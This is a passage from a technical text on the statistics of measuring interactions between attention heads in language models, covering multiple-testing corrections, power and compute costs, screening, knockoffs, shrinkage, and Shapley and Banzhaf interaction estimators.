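Bonferroni ignores correlations between estimates, so it is stricter than necessary when many estimates move together. A resampling method associated with Westfall and Young uses the data to account for these correlations. The researcher computes every pair's interaction on every prompt. Each prompt then has a one-half chance of having the signs of all its interactions flipped together, which preserves the correlations between pairs. The researcher recomputes each pair's mean, divides it by its standard error, and records the largest absolute value across pairs. Repeating the random flips and these calculations a few thousand times shows how large the maximum gets by chance, and the 95th percentile of the recorded values becomes the threshold for all pairs. The method assumes that, for a pair with no mean interaction, the per-prompt values are distributed symmetrically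 around zero.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used such a test for the effects of single heads, with 5,000 rounds of sign flips. In the language model Gemma 2-2B, 29 heads passed on at least one of two tasks. The test compared raw means, without dividing by standard errors. This controls the error rate, but the noisiest heads set the threshold for all the others. *GLOW* (2026), which groups the voxels of an image into regions and tests each region, adjusts its statistics to avoid a similar problem, because the maximum of the raw values would nearly always come from the region sizes with the most freedom to fit the data. The per-prompt standard deviation can be below 0.07 for one head pair and 0.5 for another, so a threshold on raw means in a search over pairs would miss weak but very consistent interactions.

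The same idea gives simultaneous confidence intervals, meaning that in about 95 percent of studies every interval contains its true value. The researcher resamples whole prompts with replacement and, for each pair, measures how many standard errors the resampled mean lies from the original one. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of the largest distance across pairs in each resample, the interval for every pair is its estimate plus or minus $c$ standard errors. With many prompts, $c$ would be about 4.57 if the estimates were independent, and correlation between them lowers it.

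Working with the maximum also avoids a practical limit on p-values from resampling. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the usual formula, $p = (1 + b)/(K + 1)$, where $b$ is the number of the $K$ random draws at least as extreme as the real result. With the 500 draws in *Refit the Probe*, no p-value can fall below about 0.002. A single pair would need more than 205,000 draws to pass the Bonferroni threshold for all head pairs. Even with 5,000 draws per pair, a Benjamini-Hochberg search would yield either no pairs or at least 42. The maximum needs only a few thousand draws in total because it requires estimating one 95th percentile rather than thousands of tiny probabilities.

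Choosing hypotheses from the same data used to test them can invalidate the tests. *GLOW* builds its regions from the images it analyses, and on simulated noise with strong effects added, a condition that the usual guarantee depends on failed. *GLOW* therefore rebuilt the regions for every permuted set of images. A researcher who picks promising pairs and tests them on the same prompts likewise has to repeat the selection in every round of resampling.

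### More prompts and more runs

Correcting for multiple tests raises the number of prompts needed surprisingly little. By the power formula, searching all pairs takes $(4.57 + 0.84)^2 / (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \approx 3.7$ times as many prompts as testing one pair. Going from pairs to triples multiplies the number of tests by 47, but raises the threshold only from 4.57 to 5.32 standard errors, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off quickly.

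| Search | Tests | Threshold in standard errors | Prompts relative to one test | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1.96 | 1 | 4 |
| All pairs of 144 heads | 10,296 | 4.57 | 3.7 | 10,441 |
| All triples of 144 heads | 487,344 | 5.32 | 4.8 | 497,785 |

The main obstacle is the number of forward passes. On each prompt, the search over pairs takes one intact run, 144 single ablations and 10,296 joint ablations. Detecting interactions of 0.2 logits with $\tau = 0.5$ and 80 percent power takes 184 prompts, or 1.92 million forward passes. A search for triple interactions of 0.1 logits with the same $\tau$ requires 950 prompts and about 473 million forward passes.

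Testing every pair of heads is feasible in a model as small as GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues report that ablating each of its heads on 48 prompts took 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 2,400 runs per second. At that speed, testing all pairs would take 13 minutes and all triples about 55 hours. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and ran about 270 times per second in their tests. Searching its pairs for interactions of the same size would take a little over five days, and its triples about 27 years. Larger groups or larger models therefore require either testing fewer candidates or using designs in which each run provides data on many pairs.

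### Screening by main effects

One way to save runs is to measure main effects first, then test pairs only among the components with the largest effects. Keeping the top 20 heads leaves 190 pairs, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 3.65 standard errors. The whole search, including the single ablations, then takes about 42,000 runs instead of 1.92 million.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions for 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons of Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs among the top 20 of Qwen3-4B, using 16 prompts per model. For each prompt, the study summed the interactions and compared the total with the shortfall of an additive prediction. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.18, and the study concluded that the interactions were noise and that an additive ranking was good enough. But with 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent interval from about $-0.33$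 to $0.63$, so the data are also consistent with a fairly strong relationship.

Screening works when interacting components also matter individually. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374, ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is the 0.216 by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Any sensible screen would have kept both components.

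Backup components defeat the method, because a good backup does almost nothing until something else fails. In Gong and colleagues' experiment with eleven heads on the task with Mary and John, the excess damage appeared only between the main heads and their backups:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name-copying heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
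| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects nearly add up within each group, but the groups interact by $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$ logits. Yet ablating a single backup has an average effect of less than 0.05 logits. When Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the main group by the size of their single-ablation effects, none of the eight backups made the top 20, where a random ranking would have put about one on average.

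A more sensitive measure of single effects would not solve this. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score built from these quantities can tell them apart.

Their alternative, conditional co-ablation, starts from a group of components already known to matter. It measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the known group intact and once with it ablated, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. Effects are measured as squared changes in the logits of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. The change in a candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with the known group. If the known group is the three main heads, this sum contains three pairwise interactions, three third-order interactions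 and one fourth-order interaction. The method cannot separate these terms, but it takes only 283 ablation runs per prompt.

The new ranking put about six of the eight backups in the top 20. A random backup ranked above a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for single ablation. To check that this wasn't just a response to damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage caused, size of output change, and depth. When they removed those groups instead of the main heads, the 94 percent fell to 40 percent.

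The list of eight backups came from an experiment that also ablated the main heads, so some agreement is to be expected. But a second list, which Gong and colleagues built without any such ablation, gave an even better score. The more serious limitation is that the researcher must already know at least part of the main group. In this circuit, knowing one of the three main heads was enough.

Grouping the components beforehand also reduces the number of tests. Erramilli grouped heads by the roles that earlier work had assigned them on the same task, then measured interactions between whole groups. Under mean ablation, the interaction between the main name-copying heads and the heads that work against the right answer was 1.83 logits. This was 0.75 logits (95 percent interval 0.56 to 0.93) larger than the interaction between the main heads and their backups. Three groups have only three pair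 interactions and one triple interaction, so correcting for multiple tests loses very little power. But a large group interaction does not show which heads are responsible, and Erramilli does not claim that every pair across two groups behaves alike.

### Inflated estimates at the top of the list

The pairs at the top of a long ranking are partly there by luck. If 10,296 interactions were all zero and estimated independently, the largest estimate would typically lie about 4 standard errors from zero. With 50 prompts and $\tau = 0.5$, that is 0.28 logits, more than the study's target of 0.2. Short lists have this problem too. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs among ten heads chosen in advance and singled out the pair with the strongest synergy. The largest of 45 pure-noise estimates would typically be 2.4 standard errors from zero, so a pair picked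 this way needs a fresh measurement before anyone relies on the size of its interaction.

Screening on the same runs causes a less obvious bias. If $A$ passed the screen because noise inflated its single drop by 0.1, the same noise lowers its estimated interaction with every other head by 0.1 on average, because the formula subtracts that drop. Heads that passed by luck will therefore look as if they acted in series with every other head.

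The remedy is to select on one set of prompts and estimate on another. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by their attention patterns, ablated the top 32 on one set of prompts and selected eight, favoring heads whose effect had a high lower confidence bound over those with large but uncertain effects. On 256 new prompts, ablating the eight heads did far more damage than ablating control heads from the same layers. Gong and colleagues used three separate sets when they extended their method to eight other models: 32 sequences to identify the main heads, 16 to rank the candidates and 64 to measure the damage. On the last set, the selected heads did more damage than random ones in all eight models, but they did more damage than the next most obvious heads in only five.

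How much the separation matters depends on how reliable the ranking is. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task, and the rankings from two sets of prompts correlated at 0.974. With so little noise, the estimates for the top five heads were probably hardly inflated. On new prompts, their average effect was well above that of random heads and of control heads matched by layer ($p = 0.001$ for each comparison). These were main effects, but most pair interactions are probably much smaller, and their rankings will be less stable.

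Splitting the prompts can also save runs. Suppose a researcher measures all 10,296 pairs on 80 prompts, keeps the 500 with the largest estimated interactions, and tests only those on 160 new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for 500 tests. In the example with 200 real interactions of 0.2 logits, the first stage keeps about 92 percent of the real interactions and the second detects 88 percent of those, for an overall power of about 81 percent. This takes about 940,000 runs, roughly half as many as measuring every pair on 184 prompts. Backup heads are not at a disadvantage, because the first stage ranks pairs by their interactions and not by main effects.

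Testing on new prompts does not protect against choices made after seeing the second set. For example, *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that four heads that stood out in ablation tests all ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a text-copying score. The probability of this happening by chance was 0.0013, but it rose to 0.0133 when the study allowed for having picked the best of three scores and three cut-offs. Similarly, trying three kinds of ablation and two metrics on each of 10,296 head pairs raises the number of tests to 61,776.

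Researchers may also keep adding prompts until a promising pair becomes significant, which raises the false positive rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) argues that ordinary estimates can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. It proposes anytime-valid intervals, whose guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, so researchers can look at the data after every prompt. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones at any given sample size.

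### Knockoffs

All these corrections start from p-values or standard errors, but good p-values are hard to get for interactions between a model's inputs. Another approach for these interactions adds dummy inputs, called knockoffs, and counts how often they appear in the results.

*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) developed a method for testing interactions with knockoffs in one type of network, and *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended it to others under the name Diamond. The researcher first generates a knockoff for every input feature. The knockoffs must have the same statistical relationships as the originals, so that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but they must carry no extra information about the outcome. The researcher then trains a model on the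 originals and knockoffs together and scores the interaction of every pair, including pairs that contain a knockoff, whose interactions are false by construction.

For a given score threshold, let $O$ be the number of pairs above it with two original features, $M$ the number with one original and one knockoff, and $D$ the number with two knockoffs. Diamond's estimate of the false discovery rate is

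$$\widehat{\text{FDR}} = \frac{M - D}{O}.$$

If features were paired at random, there would be equal numbers of original pairs and knockoff pairs, and twice as many mixed pairs as either. $M - D$ therefore estimates the number of false pairs among the $O$ original pairs. With 40 original pairs, 12 mixed pairs and 4 knockoff pairs above the threshold, the estimated false discovery rate is $8/40$, or 20 percent. The researcher picks the lowest threshold that keeps this rate under the target.

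Testing pairs with knockoffs works only if pairs of original features that don't interact score about as high as pairs that contain a knockoff. Standard interaction scores don't meet this condition, because two features that each matter individually tend to get a high score even when they don't interact. To correct for this, DeepROCK divides each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two features' individual scores. Diamond uses a regression to predict the pair's score from the individual scores and keeps the residual.

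Both studies tested their methods on ten artificial functions of 30 features, only ten of which mattered, using 20,000 samples and a target false discovery rate of 20 percent. The actual rate exceeded the target without the adjustment. The adjustment kept it below the target, often far below, so the methods probably missed interactions they could have found. Diamond still controlled the false discovery rate when the knockoffs were badly made, but had less power.

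In the same simulations, neither Benjamini-Hochberg nor Benjamini-Yekutieli controlled the false discovery rate when applied to permutation p-values. Benjamini-Yekutieli works under any dependence between tests as long as the p-values are valid, so the permutation p-values must have been too small.

The results on real data are harder to judge. In data on gene regulation in fruit flies, DeepROCK reported 17 interactions with one scoring method, 9 of them on a list of well-established interactions, and 14 with another, 7 of them on the list. For most types of model, three to five of Diamond's top five interactions were on the same list. The list is incomplete, so the remaining interactions may be real. Both studies explain some of the remaining interactions, such as one between $A$ and $C$, by a chain in which $A$ interacts with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, but in a well-connected network a great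 many pairs can be explained this way.

Heads and neurons have no ready equivalent of a knockoff. The method needs a model that could have used the knockoffs and learned not to, so both studies train on originals and knockoffs together. If a researcher adds a dummy head to a trained transformer and nothing reads its output, ablating it changes nothing on any prompt. Its interactions are exactly zero, so they do not show how large an interaction between real heads can get by chance. Retraining the model with dummy heads would produce a different network from the one under study.

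*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) comes closest to an exception. It applies knockoffs to features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the activations of Pythia-70M, using a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment. Because this method treats recorded activations as input data, it can show that a feature carries information about the label, but not how ablating two features together changes the model's output. Knockoffs are also less necessary in ablation studies, because measuring each pair's interaction on separate prompts already provides a usable standard error.

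### Shrinkage instead of thresholds

Some researchers would rather rank interactions than declare them significant or not. In *Higher-Order Interactions in Fitness Landscapes Are Sparse*, Eble, Joswig and colleagues (2020) studied interactions between genes and between gut microbes. Under their broad geometric definition, the number of possible interactions grows from 20 for three genes to 353,616 for five. They chose not to control the false discovery rate because they wanted a continuous picture of the interactions instead of a list of discoveries, and they argued that standard corrections ignore the geometry of their method. They limited the number of tests by letting the measured data determine which interactions to examine. This is reasonable for exploration, but they still marked results with $p < 0.05$ as significant, and they used the same measurements to select the interactions and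 calculate the p-values.

A hierarchical model offers a more systematic alternative. It treats the true interactions of all pairs as draws from a common distribution and estimates the width of that distribution from the data. If this distribution is normal around zero with standard deviation $s$, the best estimate for a pair is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \text{SE}^2}\, \hat I.$$

If $s$ is 0.05 logits and the standard error is 0.071, as with 50 prompts and $\tau = 0.5$, the shrinkage factor is one third, so an estimate of 0.30 at the top of the list shrinks to 0.10. With 184 prompts, the factor rises to 0.65.

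This approach directly addresses the exaggeration of the largest estimates, which a significance threshold makes worse. It doesn't assume that most interactions are exactly zero, which is unlikely in a nonlinear network. It also keeps pairs that would fall just below the threshold in the results.

Shrinkage estimates depend on the assumed distribution of interactions, and assuming a normal one can be badly wrong. Suppose 200 pairs have interactions of 0.2 and another 10,096 have none. The standard deviation over all pairs is only 0.028, so with 50 prompts, a statistical model that assumes a normal distribution multiplies every estimate by 0.13 and turns a real interaction of 0.2 into 0.027 on average. It also treats all pairs alike before seeing the data, although two name-copying heads in late layers are much more likely to back each other up than two random heads. Even with shrinkage, someone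 still has to choose which pairs to investigate further.

A better-fitting distribution helps with part of this problem. The researcher can assume that most interactions are close to zero and a few are large, and can use separate distributions for groups of heads with different roles. The model then gives the probability that each interaction is real. In the example, an interaction estimated at 4 standard errors from zero has a 94 percent chance of being real. At 3 standard errors, the chance is only 47 percent, even though the p-value is 0.003. If just 20 pairs interacted instead of 200, the chance at 3 standard errors would be 8 percent.

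## Estimating interactions from sampled permutations and subsets

The searches described so far keep every other component intact. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices instead average over the states of the other components, so researchers have to estimate them from a sample of subsets. The sampling error depends on how many interaction estimates use each run and on how similar the runs subtracted from each other are.

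The methods below follow the game-theoretic sign, so a backup pair has a negative interaction here.

### Restoring components in random order

The permutation estimator begins with the whole network ablated and restores the components one at a time in a random order. Take four components and the order C, A, B, D. The pairs that stand next to each other are CA, AB and BD. When the turn of A and B comes, C is already intact and D is still ablated, so the researcher computes the pair's difference in that state:

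$$v(\{A,B,C\}) - v(\{A,C\}) - v(\{B,C\}) + v(\{C\}).$$

The researcher computes a difference for each of the other two adjacent pairs in the same way, then draws a new order and repeats the process. The estimate for each pair is the average of its differences over the orders in which its two members were adjacent. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) gives this procedure for groups of any size.

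The average converges to the Shapley interaction index because an adjacent pair behaves like a single item in the order. That item is equally likely to have any number of the other components before it, from none to all, and every set of a given size is equally likely. The Shapley interaction index weights the states of the other components in the same way.

In the earlier example with four components, A and B had an interaction of $-1.2$ when C and D were both intact and zero otherwise. A and B are adjacent in 12 of the 24 possible orders, and C and D both come before them in four of those 12. The estimator therefore averages differences that are $-1.2$ a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Their mean is $-0.4$, the correct index, but their standard deviation is 0.57. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 32 differences, or about 64 orders.

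In a larger network, a given group rarely stands together. To count the orders in which it does, treat the $k$ members as one block. The block and the other $n-k$ components can stand in $(n-k+1)!$ orders, and the members can stand in $k!$ orders within the block. Dividing by the number of all orders gives

$$P(\text{adjacent}) = \frac{k!\,(n-k+1)!}{n!}.$$

For a pair this is $2/n$, or 1 in 72 for 144 heads. The table shows how quickly the chance falls with the order of the interaction:

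| Order | Chance that a given group is adjacent | Groups updated by one random order | Groups with no estimate after 100 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 72 | 143 of 10,296 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,432 | 142 of 487,344 | 97% |
| 4 | 1 in 121,836 | 141 of 17.2 million | 99.9% |

Single components don't have this problem. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) applies permutation sampling, which dates to Mann and Shapley (1960), to the factors driving a climate simulation. Each pass through an ordering of the factors gives a difference for every factor, and the estimated values add up exactly to the total effect after any number of passes. According to the paper, the saving from getting every factor's difference in one pass applies to the values of single factors and not to the full set of interactions.

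For pairs, Fumagalli and colleagues count four runs for each of the 143 adjacent pairs, or 572 runs per order. Restoring 144 heads one by one takes 145 runs, which include three of the four needed for each adjacent pair. In the fourth, the later head is restored without the earlier one. Storing results therefore reduces the total to $145 + 143 = 288$ runs per order. A given pair is adjacent in one of every 72 orders on average, so collecting an average of one difference per pair takes about $72 \times 288 = 20{,}736$ runs.

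### The Shapley-Taylor version

The related Shapley-Taylor interaction index does not require a group's members to be adjacent in the random order, so every order updates the estimate for every group. For each group, the researcher finds the member that comes first in the order, keeps all components before it intact, ablates all later components outside the group, and computes the group's difference in that state.

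This takes $2^k$ runs per group of $k$ heads. For 144 heads, that is 41,184 runs per permutation for pairs and 3.9 million for triples. Without stored results, this takes no fewer runs than waiting for groups to become adjacent, because 72 permutations at 572 runs each also come to 41,184. Storing results helps more here, since only 10,441 of the 41,184 runs for pairs are distinct.

The two indices average over different states, so the choice between them shouldn't depend on how much computation each needs. The Shapley-Taylor index measures the interaction in the state just before the first member of the group is added, when relatively few other components are intact. For a pair among 144 heads, it gives the state with all the others intact a weight of only 1/10,296, compared with 1/143 in the Shapley interaction index. A researcher who cares about the working model can instead start from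 the intact network and ablate heads in random order, which gives the intact state a weight of 1/72. Reversing the direction doesn't change the Shapley interaction index, which gives the fully intact and fully ablated states equal weight.

The Shapley-Taylor index has the advantage that its values add up to the total effect. To achieve this, it averages over permutations only for the highest interaction order that the researcher includes. The values for all lower orders describe effects in a nearly empty network. For example, if the highest order is two, the value of a single head is the effect of restoring that head while all the others stay ablated.

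### Using every subset for every interaction

Permutation sampling uses each run to estimate only a few interactions, but a run can inform the estimates of all of them. Suppose a run leaves components A, C and D intact and ablates B and E. This run has one member of the pair AB intact, both members of AC, and neither member of BE.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduced this idea, under the name maximum sample reuse, to estimate how much each training example contributes to a model. It reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of $n$ compared with sampling separately for each of $n$ examples. Standard Monte Carlo methods use each sample for only one or two values (*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, 2025).

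Fumagalli and colleagues extended the approach to interactions. The index is a sum over the states of the other components, and in each state it takes a signed sum over the states of the group. Every subset $T$ of the network occurs exactly once in this double sum, so the index is a weighted sum of the metric over all subsets. An estimator can draw $M$ subsets $T_1, \dots, T_M$ from any distribution $P$ that gives every subset a chance, and divide by that chance to correct for it:

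$$\hat I(S) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v(T_j)\, \frac{(-1)^{k-|S \cap T_j|}\; p(|T_j \setminus S|)}{P(T_j)}, \qquad p(t) = \frac{t!\,(n-k-t)!}{(n-k+1)!}.$$

Here $|S \cap T_j|$ is the number of intact group members, $|T_j \setminus S|$ is the number of other intact components, and $p$ is the Shapley weight. Replacing $p$ gives other indices from the same runs.

The estimate is an average of $M$ independent terms, which makes its variance easy to write down. Thies and colleagues prove that

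$$\text{Var}[\hat I(S)] = \frac{1}{M}\left[\sum_{T \subseteq N} v(T)^2\, \frac{p(|T \setminus S|)^2}{P(T)} - I(S)^2\right],$$

where $I(S)$ stands for the true index. This is the usual rule that a variance equals the mean square minus the square of the mean. The signs vanish because the formula squares every term. If the metric never exceeds $v_{\max}$ in size, then

$$\text{Var}[\hat I(S)] \le \frac{v_{\max}^2\, \Gamma}{M}, \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \frac{p(|T \setminus S|)^2}{P(T)}.$$

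The factor $\Gamma$ depends only on the index and on how the researcher draws subsets. For estimating the interaction of a single chosen group, the best simple choice is to draw the other components by their Shapley weights and include each member of the group independently with probability $1/2$. Then $P(T) = p/2^k$ and $\Gamma = 4^k$, the same factor that appeared earlier for independent noise with a fixed total number of runs.

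Subsets drawn for one group are poorly suited to others. To serve all groups at once, a researcher can first draw the number of intact components, with every number from 0 to $n$ equally likely, and then draw which ones. For a single component, Thies and colleagues show that $\Gamma$ grows only as $\log n$. For $k \ge 2$, it grows as $n^{k-1}$. Evaluating their formula for 144 heads gives:

| How the researcher draws subsets | Single head | Pair | Triple |
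|---|---|---|---|
| For one chosen group | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| With all subset sizes equally likely | 11 | 312 | 11,450 |

For a single pair, drawing subset sizes uniformly takes about 20 times as many runs as targeted sampling to reach the same bound. But those runs can be reused for all 10,296 pairs, whereas targeted sampling needs new runs for each pair. Uniform sampling therefore takes about 530 times fewer runs to estimate every pair. For all triples, it takes about 2,700 times fewer, even though its disadvantage on a single triple is much larger than on a single pair.

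Much of the increase comes from a few rare subsets. The run in which only A and B are ablated has a weight of 1/143 in the index for AB, but the chance of drawing it is about 1 in 1.5 million. If it is drawn, the estimator multiplies the run's metric by 10,440. This run and its mirror image, with only A and B intact, account for 146 of the 312.

SHAP-IQ reduces the problem by running every subset of the smallest and largest sizes, as long as the budget is large enough that random sampling would be expected to draw each of them at least once. With 144 heads, running every subset that has at most two heads intact or at most two ablated takes 20,882 runs. Drawing the remaining sizes uniformly then has a factor of about 154, half the original.

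The Banzhaf index is much easier to estimate because it weights every state of the other components equally. Tossing a fair coin for each component is therefore the targeted design for all groups at once, and the factor is $4^k$ regardless of network size, which for pairs is 16 instead of 312. But as the weights given earlier show, this index mostly describes a network with about half of its heads ablated.

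### Constant offsets

The variance formula contains the square of the metric itself, not the square of the differences between runs. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) identifies this as the weakness of subset reuse, because the metric is usually much larger than the change from adding one component.

The extreme case is a metric that never changes. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 whatever the researcher ablates. Every interaction is then exactly zero, and a permutation estimator would return zero from the first order, because it subtracts runs that share the same surroundings. Subset reuse adds and subtracts runs from unrelated states, in numbers that match only on average. With 10,000 sampled subsets, its standard error for a pair is

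$$\sqrt{\frac{3.0^2 \times 312}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.53.$$

Thies and colleagues use exactly such a constant function to prove that their growth rates can't be improved in general.

Subtracting a fixed baseline from every output leaves the interactions unchanged, because each difference adds as many outputs as it subtracts. SHAP-IQ subtracts $v(\emptyset)$, the metric's value when every component is ablated. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the estimator would still be unbiased without this step, but its variance would grow with $v(\emptyset)^2$.

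That baseline does not always help. In a hypothetical network whose metric is 3.0 when at least half of the 144 heads are intact and 0 otherwise, $v(\emptyset) = 0$, so subtracting it changes nothing. With 10,000 subsets, the standard error for a pair is about 0.37. Subtracting 1.5, halfway between the two values, lowers it to 0.27. Subtracting a prediction that varies with the subset works better, and this is the idea behind the fitted models that Thies and colleagues combine with subset reuse.

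### Sorting subsets into strata

In that imaginary network, the metric depends only on the number of intact heads, so all the error comes from comparing subsets of different sizes in unequal numbers. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) removes this kind of error by stratification. It divides the subsets into similar groups (strata) and averages within each group before combining the averages.

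For the pair AB, SVARM-IQ sorts subsets by the number $\ell$ of other components that are intact and by which members of the pair are intact. There are four cases for each $\ell$. If $\bar v$ is the average metric within a stratum, the Shapley interaction index is

$$I(AB) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{n-2}\left[\bar v_\ell^{\,AB} - \bar v_\ell^{\,A} - \bar v_\ell^{\,B} + \bar v_\ell^{\,\emptyset}\right],$$

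where the superscript names the members that are intact.

In a network of five components, a sampled subset might leave A, C and D intact. For the pair AB, SVARM-IQ assigns this run to the stratum where A, but not B, is intact along with two other components. For AC, it assigns the run to the stratum where both members and one other component are intact, and for BE, to the stratum where neither member and three other components are intact. Each run updates one stratum for each of the ten pairs, so SVARM-IQ still benefits from reusing every run across all pairs.

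Once every stratum contains a run, a constant offset now cancels exactly, because each stratum average includes it once. Any effect that depends only on the number of intact components also cancels exactly. In the imaginary network with the threshold at half, every stratum has zero variance, so a single run in each gives the exact answer for every pair.

Real strata still vary, because it matters which heads are intact as well as how many. For a pair, Kolpaczki and colleagues bound the variance by

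$$\text{Var}[\hat I(AB)] \le \frac{2}{\tilde M}\sum_{\text{strata}} \sigma_{\text{stratum}}^2,$$

where $\tilde M$ is the number of runs left after some preparatory ones. With 144 heads, a pair has 564 strata that need sampling, so if they all had the same variance $\sigma^2$, the bound would be $1{,}128\,\sigma^2/\tilde M$. The multiplier is larger than the 312 for plain reuse, but it applies to the variance within a stratum instead of the squared metric. Judged by these bounds, stratification pays off when the standard deviation within strata is below about half of the metric's typical distance from the baseline.

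The preparation can take many runs. The proof requires at least one run in every stratum, and obtaining these separately for all pairs of 144 heads would take about 5.8 million runs. The practical algorithm skips the preparation and lets the shared runs fill the strata, but any that stay empty count as zero, which biases the estimate. With 10,000 runs, about 14 of the 143 strata in which both members of a given pair are ablated would stay empty, mostly those with nearly all other heads intact. If the metric in those strata is 3.0, the estimate shifts by about $14 \times 3.0/143 \approx 0.3$ logits towards apparent backup. Memory also becomes a constraint, since the triples of 144 heads have about 554 million strata.

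### Worst-case bounds and typical errors

A growth rate like $n^{k-1}$ describes the metric that is hardest to estimate under the assumptions. For plain reuse, this metric is a constant function, which any researcher would correct. Kolpaczki and colleagues avoid stating their own result as a growth rate because that would treat the variances within strata as constants and hide the benefit of making them small.

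Bounds of this kind are also a poor guide to which estimator is more precise. Permutation sampling for 144 heads yields one difference per pair for every 20,736 runs, so its variance after $M$ runs is about $20{,}736\,D^2/M$, where $D$ is the standard deviation of the pair's difference across states. Plain reuse has a variance of about $312\,d^2/M$ if the metric is typically a distance $d$ from the baseline. Permutation sampling is therefore more precise when

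$$D < \sqrt{\frac{312}{20{,}736}}\; d \approx 0.12\, d.$$

If $d$ is 1.5 logits, the cut-off is 0.18. Many pairs of heads may well fall below it, since most of the interactions measured in GPT-2 small are weak. But those measurements kept all other heads intact, and a pair that interacts only in certain states could be far above the cut-off.

In a network with 14 components, the same calculation gives a cut-off of about $0.48\,d$, so permutation sampling should do better over a wider range. But reuse did better in published comparisons on problems of about this size. Fumagalli and colleagues found SHAP-IQ more accurate than permutation sampling on film reviews of 14 words, and Kolpaczki and colleagues found SVARM-IQ more accurate than both on 14 words or 16 image patches. One likely reason is that SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ run all of the smallest and largest subsets, which the calculation doesn't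 account for. Another is that Fumagalli and colleagues counted four runs for every adjacent pair instead of reusing stored results. With so few inputs, both teams could run every subset and compare the estimates with the true values. This isn't possible for 144 heads, where the ranking may be different.

Thies and colleagues tested subset reuse on 32 tabular datasets, using it to correct a fitted model. For pairs, the correction reduced the error substantially as the budget grew, but it helped less with more components. For higher orders, it made the estimates worse in some medium-sized problems, even with a large budget. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using it with fewer than 30 components, or when the number of sampled subsets is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

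For pairs of 144 heads, $n^{k-1}$ is 144, and 10,000 subsets is almost 70 times that. Yet in the imaginary network with the better baseline, the standard error was still 0.27 logits, larger than most pair interactions. Reducing it to 0.05 logits would take about 280,000 subsets. Measuring every pair with all the other heads intact takes 10,441 runs per prompt and has no error from sampling subsets, so a researcher needs a good reason to average over the other heads' states instead.

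### Dividing runs between prompts and subsets

All the errors calculated so far in this section would occur on a single prompt. Noise in the runs adds to them. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) considers independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every evaluation, which adds $2\sigma^2$ to the variance of each sampled difference for a single component. For a group of $k$ components it adds $2^k\sigma^2$, as before, so an average of $m$ independent differences has variance

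$$\text{Var}[\hat I(S)] = \frac{D^2 + 2^k \sigma^2}{m}.$$

According to the paper, estimates can be poor even when $D$ is small. In a highly redundant network, the differences hardly vary between states, but the Shapley values often shrink at least as fast as $D$, so the relative error does not improve.

With permutation sampling, a researcher can choose a new prompt for each order and use it for every run in that order. Prompt difficulty then cancels within each difference, as it does in the paired designs described earlier. Subset reuse has no such pairs of runs, so giving every subset its own new prompt replaces $v(T)^2$ in the variance formula with $v(T)^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the metric across prompts.

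This is usually still better than running each subset on many prompts. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 runs, the mean metric is typically 1.5 from the baseline, and its standard deviation between prompts is 2.0. With 100,000 subsets and a new prompt for each, the standard error for a pair is

$$\sqrt{\frac{312 \times (1.5^2 + 2.0^2)}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.14.$$

With 1,000 subsets, each evaluated on the same 100 prompts, the choice of subsets alone contributes a standard error of 0.84. Adding subsets would reduce this error, but adding prompts would not. If the prompts stayed fixed as subsets were added, the estimate would converge on the index for those 100 prompts, not for the task.

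## Estimating interactions by regression and balanced designs

Subset reuse is noisy because its error depends on the whole metric, including parts unrelated to the interaction being estimated. Regression reduces this noise by fitting a constant, the main effects and the interactions together, so that only variation the model doesn't fit adds noise to the estimates. A balanced design chooses the subsets so that some unwanted effects cancel exactly, without any fitting. As in the previous section, a backup pair has a negative interaction.

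### Fitting interaction terms to sampled subsets

A regression model with pair terms predicts the metric for a subset $T$ of intact components as

$$\hat v(T) = \beta_\emptyset + \sum_{i \in T} \beta_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq T} \beta_{ij}.$$

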